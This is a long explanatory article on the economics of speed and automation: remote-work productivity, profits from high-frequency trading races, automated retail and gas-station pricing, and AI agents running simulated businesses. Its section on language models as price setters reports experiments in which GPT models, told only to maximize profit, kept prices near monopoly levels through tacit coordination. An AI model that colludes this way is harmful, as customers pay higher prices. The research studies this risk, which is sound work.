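The pandemic could explain some of this. Employees with children at home lost more productivity, but those without children also lost a lot. The change came immediately and didn't follow infection rates or lockdown rules. The way HCL measured work is a bigger problem. Employees typically met their targets exactly, so output had little room to rise when they worked longer. The software also counted a quick chat as work if it happened by video call, but not if it happened at somebody's desk. Gibbs and colleagues reply that the working day, from start to finish, grew from 7.6 to 9.2 hours, so employees probably did work longer.

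The finding that employees dealt with fewer colleagues is less convincing. It depends on adjusting for a steep upward trend, and without that adjustment the average number of contacts inside the company rose from 19 to 23.

The study measures how much extra time coordination took when employees worked from home, but its figures from before the move also show how much time it took in an ordinary office. The smaller group spent 10.2 of its 44.7 weekly hours in meetings and calls. If these employees had needed no meetings or calls, they would have had 30% more time for everything else. The real saving would be smaller because some meetings are the work itself, such as agreeing with a client on what to build, but the figure also leaves out time spent on email.

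### How large are the effects?

The percentages in the table have different bases, so a 2% faster police response isn't comparable to 2% higher sales. The productivity figures compare firms or plants that use more data with those that use less. No company in these studies combined all the information it had.

| Study | Comparison | Effect | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2011) | Companies one standard deviation higher in use of data | 4.6% higher productivity | Good managers may explain both |
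| Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2021) | Plants with and without predictive analytics | 1.5% to 2.9% higher productivity, and almost none without a complement | Higher prices would look like higher output |
| Bajari and colleagues | More products in a category | Almost no improvement in forecasts | Covers only one kind of pooling |
| *Organizational Structure and Pricing*, earlier version | Correcting one department's biases alone | Little effect on the market | One airline, and a simulation |
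| Battiston and colleagues | Handler and operator in the same room | Response 2% faster, handler unavailable 2.5% longer | Adds conversation to written messages that everyone already had |
| Battiston and colleagues | Separating them, for violent crimes | Response 8% slower | Handlers chose which incidents to talk about |
| Gibbs and colleagues | Working from home instead of the office | 8% to 19% less output per hour | Targets limited output, and the pandemic changed home life |

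## How much do the fastest traders earn from being fastest?

Races to trade at out-of-date prices are worth roughly $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, by the broadest available estimate. In London, six firms win most of these races. The winners get this money for acting first, and nearly all of it comes from other traders.

### A race, step by step

Most stock exchanges keep an order book for each share, which is a list of the outstanding offers to buy and sell, sorted by price and then by time of arrival. A market maker is a trader who keeps offers on both sides of the book and earns the difference between their prices. Suppose a market maker offers to buy 1,000 shares at £10.00 and to sell 1,000 at £10.01. Whenever an ordinary customer buys or sells 1,000 shares, the market maker earns half a penny a share, or £5, measured from the middle price of £10.005.

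Now the price of a stock-index future jumps in Chicago, and every fast trader can work out that the share is worth £10.012. The offer to sell at £10.01 has become a stale quote, a price that no longer reflects public news. The market maker sends a message to cancel it, and at almost the same moment five other traders send orders to buy.

The exchange handles these six messages one at a time. If the cancellation arrives first, the market maker loses nothing and the senders of the other five messages get errors. If one of the orders arrives first, its sender gets 1,000 shares for £2 less than they are worth. The market maker loses that £2, and its cancellation is rejected as too late.

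Ordinary customers end up paying for this. If the market maker loses one race for every four ordinary trades, it has to earn an extra 50p on each of those trades to break even. On a trade of £10,000, that is half a basis point. (A basis point is a hundredth of a percent.)

A faster market maker would have to charge just as much. Suppose it is as fast as the other five traders and wins one race in six, and so loses an average of £1.67 per race. It could instead have raced to trade against somebody else's quote, where a one-in-six chance of winning £2 is worth 33p. Offering to trade therefore still costs it £2 per race, including the 33p it gave up. Aquilina and colleagues show that this result holds generally in a version of the model by Budish, Cramton and Shim.

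Firms spend so much on speed because even a tiny lead raises what they earn from each race. When six traders are equally fast, they can each expect 33p from a race worth £2. If one of them gets a microsecond ahead, it takes the whole £2 every time. Once the others catch up, each trader can again expect only 33p, although all of them have paid for new equipment.

### A race a minute

Until recently, researchers couldn't count these races, because ordinary market data record only changes to the order book, and an order that arrives too late doesn't change it. Aquilina and colleagues used the London Stock Exchange's message records, which include the error messages sent to the losers. They had about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015, covering the shares in the FTSE 350 index of large British-listed companies.

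The study counted a race whenever at least two participants went after the same quote, at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, which usually meant within about 200 microseconds and never more than 500.

The average share in the FTSE 100, which covers the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have come as close together as those in a race. The winner's lead over the first loser was most often 5 to 10 microseconds, with a median of 46 and an average of 79. Races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day for a typical FTSE 100 share, but accounted for 22% of the value traded in these shares.

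In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because a rival's message went through a different entry point that happened to process it faster.

Six firms accounted for more than 80% of both race wins and losses. The most successful one won 21% of the races and came first among the losers in another 18%. Four of the six mainly traded against other traders' quotes. These four did 57% of the buying and selling against stale quotes but had posted only 11% of those quotes. In the most common type of race trade, which made up about a third of the volume, one of these four took a quote from a trader outside the top six.

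The average race was worth about half a tick per share, or about £2 in total. A tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change. A second after the race, about a fifth of the winners were worse off than if they had stayed out.

These small sums added up to 0.42 basis points of everything traded, or 0.53 basis points of the trading that took place outside races. Races therefore cost someone who bought £10,000 of shares outside a race about 53p, and a pension fund that traded £1 billion about £53,000. Since customers' total trading cost, measured from the middle price, was a little over 3 basis points, Aquilina and colleagues estimate that it would fall by 17% without races.

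### From London to the world

Aquilina and colleagues estimated worldwide race profits of $4.8 billion for 2018 by multiplying the London rate of 0.42 basis points by the value of all shares traded on the world's exchanges. The estimate implies about $114 trillion of trading. They had good reason to scale by volume, because differences in trading volume accounted for 81% of the variation in daily race profits within their sample.

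The result depends heavily on how close together in time two messages must be to count as a race. A narrow limit leaves out slower competitors, while a wide one may include traders who weren't racing.

| Longest gap allowed | Share of volume in races | Cost, in basis points of all trading | Fall in trading costs without races | Worldwide prize in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% | $2.3 billion |
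| Usually about 200 microseconds (main estimate) | 21% | 0.42 | 17% | $4.8 billion |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% | $8.4 billion |

The bigger assumption is that other stock markets work like London's did in 2015. American exchanges account for more than half of the worldwide total, and the same American share trades on many exchanges. Any one exchange's quote can be stale when the price moves on another, so the true American rate could be higher. The volume figures also include some opening and closing auctions, where such races don't occur, but leave out private trading venues where they do. The estimate excludes futures, bonds and currencies.

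Volume and volatility also change from year to year. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy, the same method gives $6.5 billion to $7 billion.

The $5 billion is also what the winners take before they pay for cables, microwave towers, specialized chips and the engineers who design them, so their profit is smaller. That spending is the main waste in the business, because the people and equipment could have been doing something else, while the £2 in the example only moves from one trader to another.

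### Why more speed doesn't use up the prize

In most of the earlier cases, faster news became less of an advantage as more people got it, as happened among Kerala's fishing crews once most of them had phones.

Budish and colleagues found a different pattern in the trade between Chicago's S&P 500 futures and a New York fund that tracks the same index. When the price of one moves, the other is briefly out of line, and traders can profit from the gap. Competition shortened the typical opportunity from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit on each stayed about the same. Total profits from this one trade came to roughly $75 million a year.

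In Kerala, the price gap between markets shrank because boats carried fish from where they were plentiful to where they were scarce. But in the futures trade, each piece of news opens a new gap, whose size depends on the news. Faster traders close each gap sooner, but they can't stop the next one from opening.

The Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond's summary of this work describes a model in which trading firms choose how much to spend on speed. Some invest to trade against other firms' stale quotes, and others to protect their own. In this model, the competition eliminates the firms' net gains, while investors still pay for the race through higher trading costs.

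If this account is right, a firm's speed in microseconds matters only through its effect on the firm's rank. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017), in *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, tested this with records of every trade in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. They identified 16 high-frequency trading firms and measured how quickly each one sent an order of its own after somebody accepted one of its standing offers. For each month, they used nearly the shortest of a firm's reaction times to estimate how fast it could be.

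Faster firms earned more, but Baron and colleagues found that a firm's absolute speed made no clear difference once they accounted for its speed rank. Firms outside the top five averaged about 10,900 kronor (roughly $1,400) a day in trading revenue. Being in the top five added about 15,500 kronor, and being the fastest added another 24,600. The fastest firm therefore earned nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five.

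Over those five years, the fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds to about 10. A firm that stayed at 62 microseconds would have dropped from first place to well behind. Revenue remained just as concentrated among a few firms, even though new firms entered the market. The newcomers were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave.

A well-run firm might be both fast and good at trading, so its speed may not explain all of its earnings. Baron and colleagues therefore also looked at two occasions, in 2011 and 2012, when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections to firms that kept their computers in its data center. Three firms rose in the speed ranking and four fell. Revenue and trading volume improved more at the firms that rose, which suggests that speed was at least partly responsible. However, the comparison covers only seven firms, and they chose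 whether to buy the upgrade.

### Speed, prediction and capital

A rough estimate from the Swedish figures is that about four fifths of the fastest firm's revenue came from its speed. This assumes that it would otherwise have earned as much as firms outside the top five. The estimate is probably too high if the fastest firms also had better staff. It could be too low if even the slower firms earned some of their revenue by being faster than the rest of the market.

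The fastest firms seem to have earned more because they got more trades, not because they were better at predicting prices. Better predictions should have earned them more per krona traded, but Baron and colleagues found no consistent sign of this.

Risk and capital don't explain the fastest firms' higher earnings either. These firms also earned more relative to how much their daily revenue varied. Firms that built up large positions during the day relative to their trading volume tended to earn less. In the public filings of five high-frequency trading firms, annual trading revenue ranged from 60% to 237% of the firm's capital, so something other than capital probably limits how much they earn.

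Firms in this industry can also make money without being the fastest. Only about half of the 16 firms reacted at close to the fastest speeds, and some took around half a second. That is far too slow to win a race, so these firms must have been using their computers for something else, such as combining information from news and orders or managing a large number of positions.

Similar evidence comes from the head of Virtu, a large high-frequency trading firm, who said that 51% to 52% of its trades made money. In the London races that produced either a gain or a loss, the winner gained about 70% of the time. The two figures may not be comparable. If they are, and Virtu's other trades made money half the time, only 5% to 10% of its trades could have been wins in races like these. A firm can still earn a lot from tiny advantages if it trades often enough.

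The total revenue of electronic trading firms such as Jane Street, Citadel Securities, XTX Markets and Hudson River Trading therefore doesn't measure how much they earn from being fastest. It combines whatever they earn from races with earnings from forecasting, holding risky positions and serving customers. A firm could have a record year because it got faster, because markets were volatile or because it had more capital to trade with.

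It is also hard to tell how much the fastest firms keep after paying for their speed. According to the filings, trading profits were between 27% and 65% of trading revenue. In 2014, costs that don't depend on the number of trades, such as equipment and data lines, took 18% of revenue at Virtu, 23% at its competitor KCG and 27% at Flow Traders. On these figures, the winners still had income left after paying for the arms race, whereas in the theory the race uses it all up. But firms that grow large enough to publish accounts have usually done well, and the losers' spending, which is also part of the cost of the race, seldom becomes public.

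The speeds involved also limit what an AI-run firm could gain here. Its models might help design better trading programs or find new signals. But a language model that needs a second to answer couldn't take part in the race itself, which would be over in less than a thousandth of a second. Traders already build some of their programs directly into hardware because ordinary software is too slow.

### Rain between Chicago and New York

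If the fastest traders profit at the expense of others in the market, those others should do better when the fastest lose their lead. Shkilko and Sokolov (2020) used the weather to test this in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining*.

In 2011 and 2012, a small group of firms sent prices between Chicago and New York through chains of microwave towers, while everybody else used fiber-optic cable. The microwave links were about 30% faster because a signal travels faster through air than through glass and the towers stood in nearly a straight line. But heavy rain or snow anywhere along the route interrupted the signal. The firms' systems then switched automatically to cable, and the firms lost their speed advantage for an hour or so.

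In the 2016 version of the study, Shkilko and Sokolov combined reports from 83 weather stations along the route with trading records for funds in New York that track share indexes, bonds or gold. Heavy rain or snow fell in about a sixth of the 15-minute periods. In those periods, market makers lost less to traders who had already seen the news, trading became cheaper and prices were less volatile. Trading costs fell by more than the market makers' losses did, perhaps because more traders were willing to offer prices when they were less likely to lose money to faster traders.

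Bad weather could also affect trading by putting traders in a bad mood. Shkilko and Sokolov checked for this by using only the rain in Ohio, which all the microwave routes cross but where few financial firms have offices, and their results held.

The market worked better when news reached New York a few milliseconds later. In the cotton trade, by contrast, faster news helped, as the Atlantic telegraph brought prices in New York and Liverpool closer together. One reason for the difference is that ten days was a long time in the cotton market, while a few milliseconds make almost no difference to where goods or savings should go. Another is that every cotton merchant could read the telegraph news for free, while only a few traders had microwave links.

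Later events give the second explanation some support. In the winter of 2012–2013, one of the microwave companies began selling price updates to anybody who subscribed, and trading costs and volatility fell, as they had when it rained. Bill Harts, who ran a lobby group for high-frequency traders, argued that the study vindicated the industry because wide adoption of its tools had removed the speed differences that raised costs. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Costs did fall when access widened, but that doesn't justify the period when only a few firms had the links, and wider access to one link doesn't stop somebody from building a faster one. By 2021, firms were reportedly planning dedicated satellite links between continents.

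### What fast traders do for other people

High-frequency traders are often market makers, and other investors benefit from having somebody ready to trade. *High Frequency Trading and the New Market Makers* follows one such firm, whose arrival seems to have been crucial to the success of Chi-X, a new exchange competing with an established one. The firm took part in 14.4% of all trades, split almost evenly between the two exchanges. It earned most of its money by offering to buy and sell on both, and it usually ended the day with no net position.

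Fast traders may also make prices more accurate. *Low Latency Trading on Macroeconomic Announcements* (2021) cites work by Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, who found that high-frequency traders tend to buy before lasting price rises, sell before lasting falls, and trade against temporary pricing errors. It also cites Carrion's finding that prices reflected market-wide news faster on days when these traders were more active.

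Both benefits are real, but neither requires traders to race each other. Trading costs fell a great deal when computers replaced people on trading floors, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. A computer that updates its prices every few milliseconds could provide most of that saving. Getting news into a price ten microseconds sooner is of very little use to anybody deciding where to invest.

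Speed also gives market makers only limited protection. In London, the six fastest firms tried to cancel their stale quotes during a race only about 35% of the time, compared with 8% for everybody else. When somebody took their quotes in a race, the fastest firms lost 1.7 basis points, almost as much as the 1.9 that slower firms lost. Both groups made a little money on their quotes outside races.

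### Changing the rules

The prize comes from the way exchanges process orders, so an exchange could remove most of it without banning fast computers. Budish and colleagues propose holding an auction every tenth of a second. In the race over the £10.01 quote, the market maker would then usually have time to cancel. If it didn't, the five buyers would have to outbid each other, which would push the price up toward £10.012. The market maker would then get most of the £2 that a faster trader would otherwise have taken.

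If auctions ran ten times a second, a 10-microsecond lead would still matter when news arrived in the last 10 microseconds before an auction. That would happen for about one piece of news in 10,000.

Aquilina and colleagues estimated that auctions of this kind would cut trading costs by 17%, but they used data from London's existing market, not from an exchange that had made the switch. They worked out how much less market makers would need to charge without their losses in races. The calculation assumes that market makers would pass on the whole saving and that prices could adjust by less than a tick. Where the tick is too large for that, customers might instead find more shares on offer at the same price.

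The rain study offers some support from a real market, since removing the differences in speed made trading cheaper. But the market's rules stayed the same and only one group lost its lead, so the study can't show how a market with auctions would behave.

Several exchanges have proposed a smaller change called a speed bump, which delays some or all incoming orders. Aquilina and colleagues list proposals from IEX, the Chicago Stock Exchange, Cboe, ICE Futures and the London Metal Exchange between 2015 and 2019. If the exchange delays orders to trade but processes cancellations immediately, market makers get a head start, but the delay must be longer than the time by which they now lose races. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that slower market makers seldom try to cancel because they learn of the trade before they realize their quote is stale. If so, they are more than about 200 microseconds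 behind.

A delay of that kind could hurt ordinary customers, because a market maker could also use it to withdraw a good price after someone had tried to accept it. Regulators have had to rule on some of these proposals one at a time, and as of 2021 they had not broadly agreed on what, if anything, to do about the races. The firms that win the races have good reason to prefer the present rules, as do other businesses that earn money from the competition for speed.

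## Does faster, automated pricing raise profits?

Automated pricing seems to raise profits, but much of the gain probably comes at customers' expense. Being slower than a rival also does less harm in pricing than in trading, where a trader who reacts a few microseconds late gets nothing. A shop that changes its prices more slowly than a rival still sells its goods, and may even earn more than it would if both shops were equally fast.

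### What a manager's attention costs

In 2000 and 2001, scores of small retailers sold computer memory through Pricewatch, a website that listed the cheapest offers first. Sellers near the top of the list sold the most. Retailers could change their prices at any time, and their positions on the list moved from hour to hour, yet a typical price stayed the same for about a week. In *Costs of Managerial Attention and Activity as a Source of Sticky Prices*, Ellison, Snyder and Zhang (2018) used a year of hourly prices to work out why.

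Prices went unchanged partly because managers had other things to do. They rarely changed prices on weekends, and managers on the East and West Coasts changed them at different hours, although they were competing for many of the same customers. *An Empirical Study of Pricing Strategies in an Online Market* (2014) also uses a year of hourly data on a computer component and identifies inattention as one cause of the unchanging prices.

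Ellison and colleagues estimated what it cost managers to check the market and change prices by finding the costs that would make the managers' habits sensible. If managers checked less often than would otherwise be profitable, checking must have cost them something. For the most prominent group of sellers, each check cost about $68, roughly the price of an hour of a manager's time, while entering a new price cost almost nothing. The $68 is uncertain because it depends on how much sellers earned from persuading customers to buy upgrades. When the researchers halved those earnings, the estimate fell to $26.

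They then simulated what would happen if one seller could check and change prices for free while its rivals carried on as before. Its monthly profit on this one product rose by more than $1,500, from $6,070. About half of the increase came from no longer paying for some 11 checks a month, and the rest came from changing its price at better times. The seller still changed its price only about once a day, partly because a price cut could provoke its rivals.

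The saved time is an efficiency gain. The other half of the increase may mostly be income taken from rivals, since a seller that moves up the list pushes others down. If so, much of it would disappear once the rivals automated too. These retailers started to automate their pricing soon afterwards.

### Faster shops with lower prices

Almost twenty years later, large online retailers still differed widely in pricing speed. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2023) studied the prices of allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens. The 2021 version covers about 18 months of hourly prices and doesn't reveal which retailer is which.

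| Retailer | When it can change prices | Price of the same product, compared with A |
|---|---|---|
| A | Within the hour | |
| B | Within the hour | 7% higher |
| C | Once a day, early in the morning | 10% higher |
| D | Once a week, early on Sunday | 28% higher |
| E | Once a week, early on Sunday | 33% higher |

The two fastest retailers also reacted to the slow ones. When D changed the price of a product, A made about 13% more price changes to that product than usual over the next three days, and B made 34% more. There was no such increase before D's change, so the retailers probably weren't all responding to the same news.

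The fast retailers may have had lower costs, but differences in shipping and distribution costs weren't the main reason for the price gaps. Brown and MacKay estimated these costs by comparing prices for different quantities of a drug in identical packaging. A bottle of 60 tablets costs about as much to ship as a bottle of 30, so the part of the price that doesn't depend on the number of tablets roughly measures shipping and distribution costs. The retailers may also have had different customers, though, and a shopper who never compares prices will pay more wherever they shop.

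### Why a fast rival can lead to higher prices

It seems natural to expect a shop that can undercut its rivals within the hour to push prices down. Brown and MacKay's theory predicts the opposite, and a small example shows why. Two firms sell similar products and have no costs. Their sales depend on both prices:

q1 = 1 − p1 + 0.5 p2

q2 = 1 − p2 + 0.5 p1

If firm 2 takes firm 1's price, p1, as given, its most profitable price is 0.5 + 0.25 p1. The same formula holds for firm 1 with the prices swapped. When both set prices at the same time, each charges 0.667 and earns 0.444.

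Now suppose that firm 1 can change its price only once a week, while firm 2 can respond immediately. Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will charge 0.5 + 0.25 p1, whatever p1 turns out to be. Putting this into firm 1's sales gives

firm 1's profit = p1 × (1.25 − 0.875 p1)

which is highest when p1 is 0.714. Firm 2 then charges 0.679.

| | Equal speed | Firm 2 can always respond |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's price | 0.667 | 0.714 |
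| Firm 2's price | 0.667 | 0.679 |
| Firm 1's profit | 0.444 | 0.446 |
| Firm 2's profit | 0.444 | 0.460 |
| Total sales | 1.333 | 1.304 |

The fast firm earns 3.6% more and the slow firm 0.4% more, while customers pay higher prices and buy about 2% less. The slow firm raises its price because it knows the fast firm will follow part of the way. It also has less reason to cut its price, since the fast firm would respond before the cut had won many customers. The extra profit comes from market power, even though the firms haven't agreed on anything.

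The slow firm also has no reason to catch up. If it bought equally fast software, both prices would return to 0.667 and it would lose its 0.4% gain. The fast firm's lead could therefore last much longer than a lead in high-frequency trading, where slower firms have to invest or fall behind. But this holds only if speed is useful only for responding to rivals. A slow firm might still upgrade to follow changes in demand.

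The fast firm's price in this example is only 5% below the slow firm's, so speed alone probably doesn't explain why D and E charged about 30% more than A. Brown and MacKay estimated the effect for the five retailers by fitting a larger version of the model to the retailers' prices and market shares. In this model, the differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10%, and reduced consumer surplus by 4%. These estimates assume the theory is right, so they don't test it.

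### When both firms use algorithms

If both firms can respond immediately but can also change their minds at any moment, prices go back to 0.667. The result is different if each firm commits for a while to a rule that depends on the other's price. Software makes this commitment easy, because firms usually update their pricing programs much less often than the programs update prices.

Suppose both programs charge 0.4 plus half the rival's price. Both prices settle at 0.8, and each firm earns 0.48, or 8% more than before. If firm 2's price were fixed at 0.8, firm 1 could raise its profit to 0.49 by cutting its price to 0.7. But firm 2's program responds to the cut by charging 0.75, so firm 1 would earn only about 0.473, less than if it had kept its price at 0.8.

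A single owner of both firms would charge 1 and earn 0.5 from each, so these rules get the firms almost two thirds of the way from competition to monopoly. The programs don't need to store past prices or communicate. An outsider might think they were competing hard, since each responds to a price cut by cutting its own price half as much.

Brown and MacKay show that simple rules of this kind can sustain many different prices, so the theory doesn't predict exactly which price a market will reach. When they simulated firms that tried out pricing rules and kept the profitable ones, prices tended to settle above the competitive level.

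### German gas stations

Gas stations provide the best evidence on what happens when competitors adopt pricing software. German stations have to disclose their prices, so researchers and rival stations can follow each one closely. Trade publications suggest that AI pricing software became widely available there in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) studies the software's effect on margins.

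They didn't know which stations had bought the software, so they had to infer it. Two members of the team, Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a shorter article with the same main title, explain the method. The researchers looked for abrupt changes in four habits:

- how many times a day a station changed its prices
- how quickly it responded to its competitors
- how it responded to changes in the price of crude oil
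- how it responded to local weather

They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017, which fits when the software arrived.

A station's owner might have adopted the software because they already expected margins to change, so the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it as a sign of whether headquarters supported the technology. Headquarters' decision should depend less on conditions at any one station. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%. For a station with a margin of 8 cents per liter, that is an increase of 1.2 cents.

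Margins rose only at stations with competitors nearby. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted automated pricing, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. In an earlier version of the study, Assad and her colleagues found that margins in two-station markets didn't change when one station adopted it, but rose by 28% when both did.

In markets where every station had adopted automated pricing, a station became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. When a competitor matches a cut immediately, drivers who pass both stations see the same price at each, so the cut wins few extra customers.

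These results look more like the example with two rules than the one with a single fast firm, since one fast station wasn't enough to raise margins. They also suggest that the first station to buy the software gained little from it until its competitor did the same, although it may have sold more fuel at the same margin. The researchers couldn't tell whether competing stations used the same product, which matters because one supplier could coordinate its customers' prices. Some brands may also have introduced other changes at the same time as the software, and the estimates would then include their effects.

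### Programs that learn to keep prices high

A pricing program may learn to keep prices high even if nobody writes a rule telling it to. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed this in a simulated market using Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table of the estimated long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the latest prices in the market. It usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the table based on the result.

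The programs ended up charging well above the competitive price. When one cut its price, the other responded with its own cuts, and both returned to the high price over several periods. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion* (2026), a replication that rewrites the original code in another programming language, confirms that profits moved 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. In this market a monopolist would earn about 50% more than competing firms, so the programs earned roughly 35% to 45% more than they would have under competition.

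One good reason to doubt that this happens often in practice is that learning takes a very long time. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested several other learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper of two firms gets every customer. Algorithms that learned only from their own results needed between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle down. For a shop that changed its price every hour, that would be between 11 years and more than 1,100 years. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but only if it knew the market well enough to simulate it accurately.

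The type of algorithm also affects prices. In the experiments by Bichler and colleagues, 25 of the 28 pairings ended up close to the competitive price. The Brookings article *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* points out that in some simulations, programs stopped colluding once they had simple information, such as the fact that lower prices bring more sales. Firms would normally give their software this information because they want it to work.

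### Language models as price setters

Language models can set reasonable prices without any of this training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for competing firms in a market like Calvano's. In each period, a model received up to 100 periods of both firms' prices and its own firm's sales and profits, then wrote notes for its next turn and chose a price. Its instructions were to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention collusion. The models could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that their competitor was a computer.

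Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Prices rose above the competitive level under both. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the firms earned close to what a monopolist would. Prices and profits were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. A seller could easily choose one wording over the other without knowing that it affects prices.

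Some of the models' notes warned against starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, the researchers returned to early periods of each run, replaced a model's notes with one of the warnings and had it set prices again. The new prices were substantially higher. But such warnings can't be the whole explanation, because only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the notes mentioned price wars. In the August 2026 version of the study, the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model.

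Bichler and colleagues found that prices depend on how firms use the model. When the models chose a single price every period, using the full history of both firms' prices, they kept prices high even though the products were identical. When each model instead received a summary of its own past profits and decided once every 25 periods how often to charge each possible price, prices fell toward the competitive level. A firm might choose the second arrangement just because fewer calls to the model cost less.

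The language models also earned more than ordinary learning algorithms when the two competed. They adapted sooner, and some undercut rivals that were still experimenting. This advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used the rival's price to calculate what they would have earned at every other price. So a firm with a language model may lead only until its competitors install better conventional software.

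All of these experiments used small, simplified markets. In a real market, high prices would attract new sellers, and customers might have their own AI systems to find the cheapest offer.

### Better prices or weaker competition?

Pricing software can also raise profits by giving firms more information about what customers will pay. The extra profit may or may not come from an efficiency gain. Suppose a retailer with no costs sells 10 − p items in a rich town and 6 − p in a poorer one, where p is the price. If it has to charge the same price in both, it earns most by charging 4, which sells eight items and brings in 32. With software that sets a price for each town, it charges 5 in the rich town and 3 in the poorer one. It still sells eight items but earns 34.

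The retailer gains 2, but consumer surplus falls by 3, from 20 to 17. Total surplus falls because some of the items now go to people who value them less.

The result changes if the second town is so poor that the retailer would sell only 3 − p items there at price p. If the retailer had to set a single price, it would charge 5 and sell nothing in that town. Local pricing lets it charge 1.5 there and earn an extra 2.25. The new customers gain about 1.1, and nobody in the rich town pays more. This is an efficiency gain because local pricing brings in customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. More flexible prices can also prevent waste, for example when a shop cuts the price of food that is about to spoil.

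Weaker competition is the more likely explanation for the higher margins at the German gas stations. A station with no competitors can still use software to adjust its prices to the weather or the time of day. If these adjustments were the main source of the higher margins, margins should have risen at such stations too, but they didn't. Harrington (2024) points out that gasoline pricing is complicated enough that an outside developer could probably improve on a station's own pricing, so there may have been efficiency gains as well. Margins alone wouldn't reveal these gains if better prices mainly increased sales.

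The evidence for the wider economy is only correlational. *The Rise of AI Pricing* (Adams, Fang and colleagues, 2024) found that larger and more productive American firms were more likely to adopt AI pricing, and that adopters' sales, staff and markups grew faster. According to a related article from the Kansas City Fed, each additional percentage point in the share of a firm's pricing jobs that involved AI was associated with just over 1% more growth in sales, nearly 3% more in employment and 0.3% more in markups.

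An efficiency gain should normally raise sales per employee, but these figures suggest that sales per employee fell. Expanding firms may both hire more people and try new technology. The higher markups don't prove that competition weakened either. Adams and colleagues show that the same pattern can arise in a model with only one firm, which uses AI to learn about customer demand.

### What the law allows

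According to Clark and Ershov, a firm that adopts pricing software on its own doesn't break competition law in most countries, even if its rivals do the same and prices rise. Agreeing with rivals to fix prices through software is illegal. Suppliers such as RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords, fall between these cases. RealPage faced more than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023. In late 2025, New York banned software that coordinates rents, California passed a wider law on shared pricing algorithms, and the US Justice Department proposed a settlement limiting RealPage's use of landlords' private data.

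An AI-run firm can therefore usually keep what it earns by responding to public prices, but it takes a legal risk if it shares private data with competitors through a common supplier. It also can't expect to escape blame just because nobody understood its software. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

Stricter rules could remove more of the advantage. The Brookings article suggests barring firms from basing their prices on rivals' prices, or limiting how often they can change prices. If both firms in the example could change prices only once a week, at the same time, they would go back to charging 0.667. But a weekly limit would also prevent a shop from marking down food that will spoil before the next price change.

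## How have AI systems done when put in charge of a business?

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser, code or a bank account. Some have run whole businesses, both simulated and real, and most of the real ones lost money. The agents often misjudged what to sell and at what price, or couldn't find customers. Slow decisions were rarely the reason for the losses, since an agent can answer an email or change a price within seconds.

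### A simulated software company

In *CEO-BENCH*, Chen, Narasimhan and Liu (2026) had language models run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. Each model started with $1 million and no customers, and had 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertising, funding research and negotiating with large customers. Its score was the cash left at the end.

The model couldn't see how satisfied customers were or how much they would pay, so it had to infer both from subscriptions, cancellations and complaints. Money spent on the product might bring in revenue only weeks later, and competitors kept raising customers' expectations in the meantime. The 26 groups of customers responded differently to each advertising channel, and the model could discover some groups only by paying for market research.

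| | Final cash in best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule-based program | $15.8 million | |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.4 million | 0 of 3 |

The other 12 models finished with less than $100,000, even in their best runs. The leaders did worse overall than the table suggests, because GPT-5.6 Sol went bankrupt around day 190 in its other two runs. Qwen 3.7 Max never went bankrupt, but it lost almost two thirds of its cash even in its best run.

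The program that beat them all used no language model. It kept its prices fixed, concentrated on a few groups of customers and adjusted the company's computing capacity to recent usage. Chen and colleagues found it by trying many versions in the simulation and keeping the best, whereas the models had to learn while they spent the company's money. So a person might not have found this strategy at the first attempt either. But its success does show that a company could do well in this market without reacting to most of the news, as long as it had chosen the right customers. (Chen and colleagues loosely estimate that a perfect strategy could earn about $2.2 billion.)

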